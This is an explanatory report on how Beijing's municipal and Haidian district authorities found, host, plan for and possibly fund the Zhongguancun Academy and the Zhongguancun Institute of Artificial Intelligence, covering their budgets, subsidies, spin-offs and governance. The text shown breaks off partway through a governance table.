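# How Beijing Municipality and Haidian District Back the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence

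## The two institutions and the public authorities behind them

The Beijing Zhongguancun Academy (北京中关村学院) and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence (中关村人工智能研究院) are linked institutions in Haidian, the north-west Beijing district where Peking University, Tsinghua University and many of the city's technology companies are based. Zhongguancun was originally the name of one neighbourhood in Haidian, and many science parks, government agencies and companies now use it. The Academy trains doctoral students in artificial intelligence and in fields that combine AI with other sciences. The Institute develops technology and tries to turn it into products. Both opened in 2024.

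Media in China usually treat the two institutions as a unit backed by "Beijing" or "the state". Those terms cover a national ministry, a city government with the rank of a province, and a district government below the city. The city and district each also have their own agencies and companies. The body responsible for a particular building, appointment or sum of money varies.

### What the Academy and the Institute do

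The Academy organises its work by project and has no departments. Zhang (张, 2026) reported in *在这里，人才培养被重新定义*, a front-page article in the Ministry of Education's newspaper, China Education Daily, that its students come from more than 50 fields, including medicine and materials science. They work on national strategic tasks, supervisor-led topics or their own ideas, or in a "future laboratory" for unconventional directions. Students who want to run their own project must first defend it before a panel. One team that did so, made up of six doctoral students from several universities, is building an imaging and robotics system for breast surgery.

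Besides grades, admission depends on coding and mathematics tests and interviews, followed by two days of practical exercises that run from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. On one day, applicants work on an open-ended problem from industry using any online tools they like. On the other, they form teams, come up with an AI business and pitch it to a jury from industry and venture capital.

The students keep their places at ordinary universities. All of them come from the doctoral programmes of 31 partner universities, according to the state-television report that Capital Education (首都教育) republished as *新闻联播关注* (2026). Zhang (张, 2026) wrote "mainly", which allows for a few exceptions. Jia Zuolong, whom Zhang interviewed for *三轨并行的“闪电创业者”*, is a doctoral student of both the Academy and the Beijing Institute of Technology. He continues the physics research he began at the university, works on generative models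 with a full-time Academy supervisor, and runs a legal-AI start-up with three fellow students. Double enrolment matters for an account of public support because a university with no other role in the Academy may pay for part of such a student's training.

In June 2026 several news organisations visited and published nearly the same figures. Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), in *北京中关村两院探索发展新范式* (2026), reported about 600 students, 200 teachers and researchers, and 120 research projects, 11 of which students had proposed. Du, Li and Jia (杜, 李 and 贾, 2026), in *中关村两院“乘法效应”培育AI新人才*, a report for China News Service, gave slightly more than 600 students and expected about 330 more that year. These totals are consistent with Zhang's figure of about 330 students per annual intake, since two intakes make a little over 600. A third would bring the total above 900. In September Wang (王, 2026), in *大学“开学第一课”*,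 reported nearly 300 new students at the Academy's opening lecture, though attendance may differ from enrolment.

Dong Bin, the Academy's executive vice-president, was the source for much of what the outlets agree on, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than independent reports would be. It is also somewhat unclear which institution the figures cover. Zhang attributed the 120-odd projects to the Academy, while Du and colleagues attributed them to the Academy and the Institute together. None of this coverage included a separate headcount for the Institute.

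### "One body, two institutions"

The official formula for the relationship is "one body, two institutions, integrated development" (一体两院、融合发展). Under it, the Academy is responsible for teaching and training talent, and the Institute for advanced technology and its transfer to industry. Their joint name puts a multiplication sign between the two, which Dong told Du and colleagues stands for each institution amplifying the other. Beijing Youth Daily used an older commercial phrase, "shop in front, factory behind", to describe the arrangement, which is meant to take an idea from theory to a saleable product without interruption.

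The arrangement depends day to day on people who work on both sides. Chen Kai leads research on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other physical machines) for the two institutions jointly. He also supervises students at the Academy and founded a robotics company that the two institutions incubated, where nearly half of the technical staff are his students. The company's offices are in the AI North Latitude community, a cluster of start-ups next to the campus, and Chen told state television that the walk to campus takes three minutes. A problem that comes up at the company in the morning can be discussed in an Academy laboratory that afternoon.

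The work is less clearly divided than in the formula, because the Academy also supports commercialisation. Zhang said the Academy has an AI business school and a venture fund. Beijing Youth Daily described a "garage platform" company under the Academy's education foundation, part of a system for settling income from intellectual property and donated shares when a start-up is formed. Jia's company also got office space and early development resources through the Academy.

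"One body" fairly describes the projects and staff that the Academy and the Institute share, but it does not establish whether they keep common accounts or whether a decision about one binds the other. Reading a budget line that names only the Academy as support for the Institute therefore requires an extra assumption.

### Founding dates and founders

The Ministry of Education and Beijing Municipality launched the Academy together in 2024, according to Zhang, and state television also named them as joint founders. A preparatory group formed on 7 June 2024, and the first students entered on 13 September. *Education Adapts to Technology, Talent Follows Industry Trends*, a translated Deep News article on an investors' website, reports that the future campus that June consisted of empty buildings awaiting construction work, and that the first intake was more than 300 doctoral students.

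There is less evidence about the Institute. Beijing Youth Daily reported in mid-June 2026 that both institutions were less than two years old, and Deep News reported that the Institute's head took up the post in 2024, so 2024 is a reasonably safe founding year. Neither outlet gave an exact date or named the authority that founded the Institute. Its founders may differ from the Academy's, even if the two share laboratories.

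### Three levels of government and four bodies called Zhongguancun

The Ministry of Education is part of the national government. Beijing Municipality is the next level down, and its main department for this field is the Science and Technology Commission. Haidian District is one of the municipality's districts. The Communist Party has its own structure alongside the government at each level. In March 2025, according to Beijing Youth Daily, the city's Party committee set up a leading group to coordinate education, technology and talent, with its office inside the Science and Technology Commission.

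The name Zhongguancun cuts across these levels, and it is the easiest way to credit the wrong government.

| Body | Level | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Zhongguancun Administrative Committee | Municipality | Agency of the city government for the Zhongguancun science parks |
| Zhongguancun Science City Administrative Committee | Haidian District | Administration of the innovation zone that covers Haidian and part of Changping District |
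| Zhongguancun Development Group | Municipality | State-owned company for science parks, investment and services |
| Science City investment company | Haidian District, to judge by its name | Investment company linked to the Science City |

The Beijing Municipal Government's page *Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission and Zhongguancun Science Park Administrative Committee* describes the Administrative Committee as an agency dispatched by the city government, with the rank of a municipal bureau. It works from the same location as the Science and Technology Commission. The two have one joint list of duties, so for most purposes an act of the Committee is also an act of the Commission.

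The Science City committee has almost the same name as the municipal Administrative Committee but answers to different people. The guest list that Capital Normal University (首都师范大学, 2026) published for the opening of its AI school in June 2026 lists Haidian's Party secretary as also heading the Science City's Party working committee. It lists a deputy director of the municipal Administrative Committee separately, under that body's own name. The district has made policy for the Science City since at least 2019, when the Haidian District People's Government issued its *Fifteen Measures for Accelerating the Innovation-driven Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) for the zone and addressed them to its own townships and offices. The Science City extends beyond Haidian, however, because the Beijing Municipal Government draws its boundary to include parts of neighbouring Changping, including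 a life-science park.

The Development Group, known in English as ZGC Group, is a municipal enterprise dating from 2010, although its English profile lists no shareholders. It reports registered capital of 16.9 billion yuan, stakes in 117 funds, and investments in more than 2,000 companies and projects. When such a company buys shares in a start-up or rents out a building, the state is involved as an owner that expects something in return, which is different from assigning money in a government budget. The same distinction applies to the Science City investment company. Its name suggests a link to Haidian, but only a share register would prove who owns it.

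### What "backing" can mean

"Backing" an institution can mean four things, which are often conflated. An authority *founds* an institution when it decides to create it. It *supervises* the institution when it is formally responsible for it afterwards. It *funds* the institution when it supplies money, whether through a budget appropriation, a project grant or an investment. It *hosts* the institution when the institution works on the authority's territory and relies on the authority for premises and local services. One government may do all four, but it does not have to.

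Haidian District's role has varied between institutions. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the district and the Science and Technology Commission together launched the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an older research institute, in November 2018. The accounts of the Zhongguancun Academy's founding mention the ministry and the city but not the district.

Haidian's clearest support for the Academy is hosting it. The campus occupies zone C of the Dayue Information Technology Park, with the AI North Latitude community a few hundred metres away in zone D, as CCTV News (央视新闻) showed in *活力中国调研行丨打破传统授课模式* (2026). The location alone does not establish who owns the buildings or pays the rent. The district also shares responsibility for space with the city. On a visit in July 2026, the mayor, Yin Yong, told both city departments and Haidian to strengthen the two institutions'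 supply of computing power, data and space, as Qianlong (千龙网) reported in *殷勇在北京中关村学院与中关村人工智能研究院调研时强调* (2026).

It is harder to determine who supervises the Zhongguancun Academy, partly because the answer may depend on whether it is a "new-type R&D institution" (新型研发机构). This is the Chinese administrative term for a research body that has public support but more freedom over staff, projects and spending than a traditional state institute. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is one of the best known, and the city government attributes the vitality of such bodies to their "flexible systems and mechanisms". The Science and Technology Commission's duties include the preparation and administration of such institutions. If the Zhongguancun Academy is one, the Commission is most likely its supervising authority.

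It is unclear whether the Academy counts as a "new-type R&D institution". State television called it a "new-type education and research institution" and then said that Beijing has ten "such" new-type R&D institutions, which implies that the Academy is one of them. Qianlong's report on the mayor's visit instead used "new-type higher education institution" and said the mayor urged the Academy and the Institute to cooperate with new-type R&D institutions, which suggests that those are separate bodies. A deputy director of the Commission spoke for the city in CCTV News's *活力中国调研行丨一条连廊连起产学研* (2026), a segment largely about the Academy, but this shows close interest rather than a formal designation. The Institute's applied research fits the category better, but none of these reports applied the label to it by name.

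Neither of the "national" labels applied to the Academy shows who funds it. Qianlong's report called it "national-level" (国家级), which describes its standing. The term suits an institution that a ministry helped to found, and it would suit the Academy equally well if the city paid for everything. In July 2026 the city's Party leading group called for building a "National AI Academy" to a high standard, as Wu (吴, 2026) reported in *北京发布人工智能赋能科学研究实施方案*, and by September Wang was writing of the "National AI Academy (Beijing)" and the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy as one institution. The plan that used the new title came from Beijing's own Party committee. Showing who pays requires a budget line, grant notice or lease that names a government.

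## What Beijing's AI plans ask of the two institutions

Beijing's AI plans serve the larger aim of making the city an "international centre for science and technology innovation". This is one of the capital's four official roles, alongside those in politics, culture and international exchange, as the mayor told the municipal people's congress in January 2026 (Yin (2026), in *Report on the Work of the Government*). A month earlier, Xi Jinping extended the innovation centre to neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, according to *创新的中关村，见证科技革命的“奇点时刻”* (2026), an article on the news site Huanqiu.

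The city's targets are in *北京市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), the outline of its 15th Five-Year Plan, which the congress approved on 29 January 2026. By 2030, Beijing wants research and development spending to exceed 6% of economic output, compared with about 6% in 2025, and high-value invention patents to reach about 240 per 10,000 residents, up from 180.7.

The planners put Haidian at the core of the city's AI industry and told the other districts to develop their own specialities. Yuan (2025) reported in *Zhongguancun hosts advances in AI and develops industry's ecosystem* that Haidian had 1,900 AI companies in mid-2025, including 26 unicorns (start-ups valued at $1 billion or more). About 70% of Beijing's AI unicorns were in Zhongguancun Science City. The Academy and the Institute therefore opened in a district that already had most of the city's leading AI start-ups.

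### Plans that name the Academy and plans that cover its field

The most direct instruction to the Academy, 建好中关村学院 ("build the Zhongguancun Academy well"), appears in the Five-Year Plan's chapter on education, technology and talent, in a paragraph about "task-driven" training. Under this approach, universities and research institutes teach through real research tasks, so that one project produces both results and trained people. The Academy's project system already works this way. The instruction comes with no student target, budget or separate deadline.

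In the same sentence, they urged new-type R&D institutions to do more training in frontier fields. They listed this separately from building the Academy, which suggests that the city may not regard the Academy as simply one of those institutions. The evidence is weak because items in such lists often overlap.

Haidian officials also named the Academy in an April 2025 draft for the AI North Latitude community. They cited it as a reason to build there but gave it no task. No municipal or district plan is known to name the Institute.

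Most of Beijing's AI plans cover the two institutions' field but give neither a known task. The city's main AI action plan, released on 5 January 2026, has nine initiatives. It aims to grow the core AI industry past 1 trillion yuan ($142.5 billion) within two years, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026).

Wang Nan (2026), in China City News, traced that plan back to several earlier ones. In one of them, from July 2024, the city aimed to have three to five advanced foundation models, 100 good industry models and 1,000 successful applications by the end of 2025. The Academy was then a preparatory group about a month old, so one would not expect that plan to include work for it.

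Mayor Yin's work report also mentions neither the Academy nor the Institute in its review of 2025, which covers the opening of permanent sites for three national laboratories, the start of a university technology-transfer centre and a total of more than 30,000 national high-tech enterprises. Huanqiu's *财经聚焦·地方两会经济“拼”图* (2026) reports that for 2026 the city promised to support an AI cluster in the Science City, large computing clusters built on Chinese technology and a centre for language-model training text. Both institutions could benefit from these facilities, as could every other AI laboratory in Haidian.

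District plans can be just as general. Haidian District Government's *海淀区“人工智能+养老”三年行动计划（2026-2028年）*, a draft on AI in elderly care, encourages universities, research institutes and leading AI firms to set up joint research bodies. That description would cover the Academy and many of its neighbours.

### The 2026–28 plan for AI in scientific research

On 1 July 2026 Beijing published a plan for using AI in scientific research. It has 18 tasks in five areas: autonomous laboratories, applications, scientific models, data, and the people and partnerships that support the work. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) lists six priority fields for applications, including materials science, healthcare and quantum technology. An earlier draft for 2025–27 had 13 tasks, according to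 the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *关于《北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*.

Beijing's plans centre on autonomous laboratories, in which software proposes a hypothesis and designs an experiment, robots and high-throughput equipment carry it out, and the results go back into the model to guide the next round. The city hopes that an "AI scientist" will eventually take over the repetitive experimental design and data sorting that now occupy research teams for months, according to People's Daily Online's *北京市、2028年までに世界的な「AI for Science」イノベーション中枢の構築を目指す* (2026).

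Neither of these accounts of the 2026–28 plan mentions the Academy or the Institute by its usual name. However, People's Daily Online reported that the plan includes building the "National AI Academy", the title the press was using for the Zhongguancun Academy by September. People's Daily Online did not identify the body, but the city probably already meant the Academy in July. If so, the plan gives it a place, probably in training people who combine AI with another science, since the measure appears alongside the training and recruitment of such people. The Institute has no known second title that would link it to the plan in the same way.

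The two institutions' work overlaps with the plan. The robotics company Chen Kai founded is developing a laboratory robot, which CCTV News filmed learning to pick up test tubes and dispense measured amounts of solution. An autonomous laboratory would need machines like this. This makes the institutions plausible participants, but no published assignment links the robot to the plan.

### Commercialising university research

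The Academy has a more specific role in a national programme for putting university research to use. The Ministry of Education is setting up regional technology-transfer centres in places with strong industries, plenty of research and active investors. Each centre is meant to give universities a single place to take inventions that might become products.

Haidian won approval in June 2025 to build the centre for AI (Bai, 2025, *2025人工智能+大会丨助推AI成果转化落地 中关村原生引擎重磅发布*). The Development Group, Haidian and the Academy then launched it under the joint guidance of the ministry and the city government. They set up a company to run it, Zhongguancun Yuansheng Yinqing (中关村原生引擎, roughly "Zhongguancun Native Engine"), which made its public debut at an AI conference on 16 November 2025.

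Before a start-up exists, the company is supposed to look for promising inventions at universities across the country, assess them and find money for them. It should also arrange computing power, a test of whether the idea works (a "proof of concept") and a first setting in which to use it. It is then supposed to match inventions with buyers or licensees, and incubate teams that form their own companies. According to Bai, the Development Group contributes its commercial experience, which the company combines with university projects and policy resources. Bai did not detail the Academy's duties or the company's shareholdings, so the joint launch does not show that the Academy owns part of the company.

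Bai lists the Academy among the founders but not the Institute, which is odd because the official division of labour makes the Institute responsible for transfer to industry. The Academy may have seemed the natural choice because the centre serves universities and the Academy already works with 31 partner universities. It may also have acted for both institutions, but Bai did not report that.

The city has since included the technology-transfer programme in its Five-Year Plan, where it promises to "build well" the national university technology-transfer centre in Beijing and lists the centre as a major project. The plan uses the centre's general name, without "AI", and assigns none of the work to the Academy, whose role in the centre is known from the launch.

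The two institutions also incubate projects themselves, separately from the national centre. Beijing Youth Daily reported that by June 2026 they were incubating more than 100 research results and start-up projects, with over 300 million yuan in total financing. The newspaper also reported that Chen's company had raised 300 million yuan in three rounds, and that another company, which applies AI to energy, had raised 100 million. The institutions helped the energy company's founder, Wang Yue, who leads their energy research, find a business partner to serve as chief executive.

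Those two companies account for 400 million yuan, more than the minimum figure given for all the projects combined. Most of the known money has therefore gone to two firms whose founders hold senior research posts, unless the figures come from different dates or use different definitions. This is good evidence that the institutions can help their own staff start companies, but much weaker evidence that they can do the same for universities across the country, which is the national centre's task.

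### Drawing firms to northern Haidian

Haidian's plan for the AI North Latitude community began as a response to a property problem. In *关于《中关村AI北纬社区建设项目方案（征求意见稿）》起草说明*, the note that accompanied the April 2025 draft, officials wrote that promising AI firms were small, fast-growing and sensitive to rent. Southern Haidian lacked large, good-quality premises, and firms were leaving at a time when Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Suzhou were offering rent relief. In the north of the Science City, however, a lot of business space had come onto the market at once, and owners were under pressure to fill it.

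The officials proposed using the arrival of "national-level" research bodies to start an AI cluster there, and named the Academy and a national laboratory as such bodies. They asked for an existing park with at least 60,000 square metres of business space. That space had to include an incubator of at least 4,000 square metres or have room for one. Flats, hotels, shops, schools and medical services had to be nearby. Park operators would apply in an open competition. The Science City Administrative Committee would review their proposals, sign a task agreement with the winner and check its reports.

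The main attraction for tenants was free or cheap rent on a three-year lease:

| Tenant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong project or firm commercialising research from leading universities, institutes or new-type R&D institutions | Free | Free | Free |
| Eligible firm new to the area | Free | Free | Half rent |
| Eligible firm already in the area | Free | Half rent | Full rent |

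Under a consultation draft, the subsidy would cover up to 1,000 square metres per firm or project, and total support for the community, including services and the incubator, could not exceed 130 million yuan. The draft does not show what the district later paid or what any tenant received.

This draft required only the Academy's presence and placed the obligations on the park operator. The Academy's spin-offs could benefit, however, because a team commercialising research from a leading institution could qualify for three rent-free years, the best terms on offer.

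Liu (2026) reports in *Beijing's Zhongguancun AI hub builds home for tech startups* that the community opened in 2025 and had attracted more than 120 AI companies and projects by June 2026. It offered them offices, computing power and help with recruitment and business development. The incubator was also running, and its head, Dong Bo, told CCTV News that it was like an incubator inside a school, while the Academy was like a school inside an incubator.

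The services and tenants that the draft envisaged had therefore arrived within about a year. It is unknown whether the space had too, because no figure has come to light for the floor area that opened. The number of tenants is a poor guide to it. 120 tenants would need an average of about 470 square metres each to fill 60,000 square metres, less 4,000 for the incubator, and that is a lot for a young start-up.

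It is also hard to tell how much of the growth is due to the Academy. CCTV News found that quite a few of the start-up projects came from it, which suggests that it does supply the community with companies. The officials' larger hope was that its presence would attract outside firms too, but cheap rent alone could have attracted them. The published totals do not separate Academy spin-offs from firms that moved in from elsewhere.

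The city supports growth in northern Haidian but does not expect all of the resulting industry to stay in the district. The Five-Year Plan calls for innovation, industry and public services to extend into the north of the Science City. It also calls for Changping District and the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a manufacturing zone in the south-east of the city, to turn robotics research from Haidian into products. A robotics firm from the Academy could meet both aims by keeping its researchers near the campus and building its factory elsewhere.

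### Training young people

The Academy also teaches school pupils through the Beijing Youth AI Academy (Haidian) (北京少年人工智能学院（海淀）), which it set up to train future leaders in AI from what it calls the "AI-native generation". By June 2026 the youth academy had admitted its first 60 pupils, Beijing Youth Daily reported. They spend more than 100 days a year at the Academy, take over ten courses and have weekly training in current AI methods. They also join research projects in teams that mix schools and age groups, and present their progress at a mid-term event.

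One second-year middle school pupil wrote 35,000 lines of code in nine days for an AI-based game. The pupil and classmates also built an assistant that marks English essays, to help with grammar and reduce teachers' workload. The newspaper chose a striking case and has not published results for the other pupils.

The youth academy, with sixty pupils, is a small, intensive addition to a much broader policy. Beijing began promoting AI education in all its primary and secondary schools in 2025, and AI applications had reached 87.7% of them by early 2026, according to Yang's *Beijing schools drive AI integration in education* (2026). The youth academy is closer to another aim in the Five-Year Plan, which is to connect schools with universities and keep selecting teenagers with outstanding potential in basic sciences such as mathematics and physics. The connection is only one of purpose, since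 that passage does not name the youth academy.

### Work on AI safety

No known municipal or Haidian plan assigns AI safety work to the Academy or the Institute. In the Five-Year Plan, the city did promise standards for AI safety, governance and ethics, and better protection for data, models and computing infrastructure. It listed privacy leaks, false output, algorithmic discrimination and models' tendency to make things up as risks to prevent. The plan's list of major projects includes building the capacity to govern AI safety, but no institution is listed as responsible for it.

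Haidian's draft AI subsidy measures for the Science City offered support for safety and ethics platforms but again did not assign the work to either institution. Researchers at the Academy or the Institute may still study AI safety on their own initiative or under a separate contract.

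## Public money and support in kind

No known budget line, grant notice or lease gives a figure for public support to the Academy or the Institute. The city and Haidian both spend heavily on research and AI, and some of that money may well reach the two institutions. However, the published amounts are totals for whole policy areas, ceilings on subsidies, or capital that start-ups have raised from investors.

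### Budget appropriations

The most direct form of funding is an appropriation, an amount that a government enters in its budget and pays to a department or institution. The Beijing Municipal Finance Bureau (北京市财政局) planned 48.43 billion yuan of municipal spending on science and technology for 2025 (*关于北京市2024年预算执行情况和2025年预算的报告*, 2025) and 47.96 billion for 2026 (*关于北京市2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算的报告*, 2026). Both reports list new-type R&D institutions and the national laboratories in Beijing among the recipients, but neither names the Academy or the Institute.

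The bureau also promised more money in 2026 for developing education, technology and talent together. Beijing Youth Daily called the two institutions a "vivid example" of that policy, so they could benefit, but the bureau did not give an amount or list the recipients.

The Academy could also get money from outside the science budget. It teaches students, so it might draw on the 55.04 billion yuan for education, and the city's 86 billion yuan of fixed-asset investment might cover building work on its campus. The bureau mentioned neither institution in the education and fixed-asset investment parts of its 2026 report.

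Two municipal bodies that work closely with research institutes publish their own budgets. The Science and Technology Commission's 2026 budget is 10.34 billion yuan, up 842 million yuan (8.86%) from 2025. The Commission attributes the increase partly to more support for new-type R&D institutions, but it is unclear whether the Academy counts as one. The increase also covers staff costs, basic research and new programmes for drug manufacturing and commercialisation, so any estimate of the Academy's share would be a guess. The Zhongguancun Administrative Committee's 2026 budget is much smaller and almost unchanged from 2025.

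| Budget | Amount (yuan) | Academy or Institute named? |
|---|---|---|
| City, science and technology, 2025 | 48.43 billion | No, in the budget report |
| City, science and technology, 2026 | 47.96 billion | No, in the budget report |
| Science and Technology Commission, 2026 | 10.34 billion | No, in the explanatory text |
| Zhongguancun Administrative Committee, 2026 | 1.86 billion | No, in the explanatory text |

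Adding these amounts together would count some money twice, because most of the Commission's money comes from the municipal budget. The Commission and the Committee also list the same 19 subordinate units, so their budgets may overlap too.

The Academy and the Institute are not among those 19 units, which include the offices for laboratory animals and science prizes. Their absence is weak evidence about funding, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission helped to launch, is not on the list either. About 97% of the Commission's budget is for projects, and project money can go to outside bodies. A payment to the Academy would more likely appear in the project tables annexed to the budget than in the explanatory text.

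The Finance Bureau also publishes more detailed tables. Those in *北京市2024年预算执行情况和2025年预算* (2025) run to more than 250 pages, with separate schedules for capital construction, transfers to districts and government purchases of services. The main tables list spending by function, with rows such as "audit work" and "intellectual property strategy", so a larger row could include money for a single institution.

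They also show what the city spent in 2024, the year the Academy opened. The city revised its overall budget that year but left the science and technology total unchanged, so it did not formally add money there for the new institution. But it spent 3.8 billion yuan on capital construction under that heading, compared with the 2 billion planned. Converting a campus or work on laboratories elsewhere in Beijing could account for some of the difference.

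Haidian has its own budget, so the municipal figures don't show what the district pays. In 2025 the districts received only about 300 million of the 43.86 billion yuan that the city spent on science from local funds, excluding construction. But for 2026 the city planned to send the districts 221.6 billion yuan for all purposes, and each district decides how to use the general part of those transfers. So if Haidian paid the Academy, some of the money might have come from the city.

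### Competitive project grants

Researchers apply for a grant, usually in competition with others, and must spend it on a particular project. Municipal grants would most likely come from the Science and Technology Commission, which manages the city's research programmes and natural science fund. The Commission is also responsible for open challenges, in which the government publishes a technical problem and teams compete to solve it.

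Haidian has proposed grants of its own. In February 2025, the Science City's Administrative Committee released draft AI measures for consultation, including up to 300 million yuan a year for potentially disruptive research, such as new model architectures and brain-inspired AI. A single project could receive up to 30 million yuan, depending on its originality and research spending. The committee did not restrict these grants to companies, so the Academy or the Institute could in principle apply.

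There is no known grant to either the Academy or the Institute. The Academy's leadership reported about 120 research projects in June 2026, but this is not evidence of 120 grants, because an institution can also fund projects with its own money or a company's. A partner university might also hold a grant and use it to pay for a doctoral student's work at the Academy, in which case the university would appear as the recipient.

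### Premises, computing power and housing

It is hard to say how much public support the Academy's premises represent, because without a lease there is no way to tell whether it pays market rent, reduced rent or nothing. If a public landlord waived the rent, the support might not appear as spending in any budget. If the city gave the Academy money for rent, that money would already be part of an appropriation, and counting the premises separately would count the support twice.

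The same is true of computing power. The mayor asked for a stronger supply in July 2026, but that request does not show what anyone has delivered. Computing power was one of Chen Kai's main worries about starting a robotics company before joining the two institutions, along with money and staff, according to Beijing Youth Daily. The chance to run a company part-time, together with the institutions' venture platform, persuaded Chen to go ahead. The newspaper did not report how much computing power the company received or who paid for it.

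Some resources may come from partners outside government. The newspaper also reported that the two institutions have developed an industrial park with 19 joint research organisations, but it did not describe what each side contributes.

Housing support goes to individual researchers. By mid-2025 Haidian was offering skilled workers more than 20,000 flats, nearly 1,000 of them furnished and ready to move into. *Beijing's Haidian offers perks for tech and research professionals* (Yang, 2025) reports that qualified applicants could get up to 60% off the rent for up to six years. The city's Party leading group for education, technology and talent has also promoted help with medical care and school places.

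Haidian's housing could help the Academy and the Institute recruit, and their staff may well be eligible. But the district government offers it across the whole district, and it is unknown how many flats, if any, have gone to people at either institution.

### Subsidies for companies

Public money for companies near the Academy is easier to find than money for the Academy itself. The Science City committee wrote its 2025 draft to upgrade an earlier AI policy. It wanted to cut model developers' research costs and encourage Chinese technology, according to its drafting note. No final version has been found, so the amounts are still proposals.

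The committee proposed to refund up to 50% of what a large-model company spends on domestic computing power, with a limit of 20 million yuan a year. The limit would affect any company spending more than 40 million, although the committee could raise it for major projects. The district planned to spend no more than 300 million yuan a year on computing subsidies, enough to pay the full 20 million to 15 companies.

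The Institute would probably not qualify for this refund. The committee wrote the clause for companies that build general-purpose or industry-specific large models, and it does not mention research institutes. The Institute might qualify if it turned out to be legally a company, or if it bought computing power through one.

Its spin-offs have a better claim. Chen's company, Shendu Jizhi (深度机智), released PhysBrain 1.0, a general-purpose foundation model for robots, during the 2026 Zhongguancun Forum, so it builds the kind of model the committee wanted to support. A refund would reduce the company's costs, but it would not be income for the Institute.

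Other parts of the draft are open to a wider range of applicants:

| Purpose | Who could receive money | Maximum (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories applying large models in one industry | Companies, research institutes and others that run them | 10 million |
| Shared platforms, such as model testing or safety and ethics | Organisations that build them | 30 million |
| Datasets for companies developing large models | Data suppliers with no ownership link to the buyer | 3 million, and no more than 30% of the sale |
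| AI incubators | Operators | 20 million |

The laboratory funding suits the Institute best, since the committee explicitly included research institutes. These laboratories would manage data, develop and test technology, and write standards for an industry. The Institute could also supply datasets, but selling them to one of its own spin-offs might not count. The committee also offered computing power to research teams with a major technical breakthrough or a large potential market. It did not require teams to have formed a company, so a team still working inside the Academy might be eligible.

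The district probably did not expect to spend up to every limit in the draft. The six annual ceilings total 950 million yuan. Huanqiu reported that in November 2025 Sui Xiaofeng, a deputy head of Haidian, told investors in Shanghai that the district's ten latest measures for industry, finance and other areas had a total budget of more than 1 billion yuan. If the AI measures were among the ten and kept their original ceilings, they could use up most of that budget. The district may have cut the ceilings in a final version, or may have expected to spend much less than they allow.

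The city offers smaller payments to more firms. The Zhongguancun Administrative Committee has set aside 450 million yuan in 2026 to help high-tech companies grow. A company can receive up to 100,000 yuan when it first qualifies as a national high-tech enterprise and up to 50,000 when it renews that status. It can get another 100,000 when it first makes the city's list of high-tech firms that have outgrown the official "small" category. Haidian's draft plan offered the strongest research teams three rent-free years in the AI North Latitude community, which might save an Academy spin-off far more than these payments.

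### The education foundation and its company

The Academy may also earn something from companies its researchers start. Any such income would probably come through its education foundation (北京中关村学院教育基金会) and the foundation's "garage platform" company, which are part of the arrangement for settling intellectual-property income and donated shares at the outset. Beijing Youth Daily called the terms generous and said they encourage students and staff to start businesses.

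Researchers often build a company on inventions they made with an institution's staff and equipment, so the institution may want a share of the proceeds. Agreeing on that share early can prevent trouble later, because it is easier to do while the company is worth little than after investors have put in money. It also lets investors see from the start who owns what.

"Donated shares" probably means that founders give part of their company to the foundation or to the garage platform. If the foundation held 5% of a company worth 100 million yuan, for example, its stake would be worth 5 million yuan on paper. The foundation would have cash for the Academy only after selling shares or receiving dividends, and the stake could shrink or become worthless before then.

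The real percentages are unknown, and so are the foundation's assets and donors. It is unclear whether the foundation supports the Institute, since it is named only after the Academy. Even if it gives the Academy a large sum, that may not be public money, because a foundation can raise funds from companies and individuals or by selling shares.

### Investment in spin-offs

The largest sums linked to the two institutions by name are investments in their spin-offs, chiefly the 400 million yuan raised by Shendu Jizhi and Wang Yue's energy company, Xinzhu Shidai (新烛时代). The lower total of "over 300 million" for all the spin-offs may exclude money the companies raised before the institutions began incubating them.

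Whatever the true total, the money is the companies' capital, not income for the Academy or the Institute. Investors receive shares, and the companies can spend the money on staff, equipment and product development. The institutions benefit financially only if they or the foundation own shares, or if they have a right to income from the intellectual property.

Some of this investment may still come from the state. By the end of 2025, eight municipal investment funds had put 25.7 billion yuan into 290 projects, and the Finance Bureau credited them with attracting another 129 billion in equity and loans. The bureau plans to rely more on such funds and on capital injections to support industry. Beijing Youth Daily did not name the investors in Shendu Jizhi or Xinzhu Shidai. If a municipal fund was among them, the city would own part of a spin-off, though none of that money would have gone to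 the Academy or the Institute.

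## Who supervises and runs the two institutions

In China, a supervising authority, a council, a Party organisation and the institution's own executives usually share power over a research or teaching body, so the government that funds it does not necessarily run it. The institution's legal form affects how much each party can decide. Public sources identify the executives of the Academy and the Institute but contain very little else about how the two are governed.

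### What each body can decide

An institution's *legal form* is the type of organisation it registers as. Most public universities are public institutions (事业单位), a form for state-sponsored bodies that provide services such as education. Other bodies register as non-profit organisations or companies. All three can own property and sign contracts in their own name, but only a company can pay profits to its owners. A new-type R&D institution can take any of these forms, so knowing whether the Academy is one would not establish its legal form.

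The *supervising authority*, which need not be the founder, oversees the institution from outside and often appoints its leaders. Under Beijing Health Vocational College's draft charter, the city government established the college, but the municipal health commission sponsors it and appoints its leaders. According to the Beijing College of Social Administration's charter, the national Ministry of Civil Affairs sponsors the college and appoints its president and vice-presidents, the city government approved it, and the Ministry of Education keeps it on file. The college is still a separate legal person that manages its own affairs.

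In many research institutions a council makes the main decisions, such as approving the budget and choosing the president. In ordinary public universities the council mostly advises. The Party committee decides major matters and senior posts, and the president runs the university under its leadership. The Party organisation usually has a smaller formal role in a private company or a non-profit.

The *executives* do the daily work of management. They hire staff, start and stop projects, and spend the budget.

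### What is known about each institution

Labindex's *ZGCA*, an unofficial online profile, gives the most detailed account of who supervises the two institutions. It is undated, though its latest news item is from January 2026, and it cites no charter or registration record. The table combines this profile with press reports and Shao Bin's home page.

| | Academy | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Not found | Not found |
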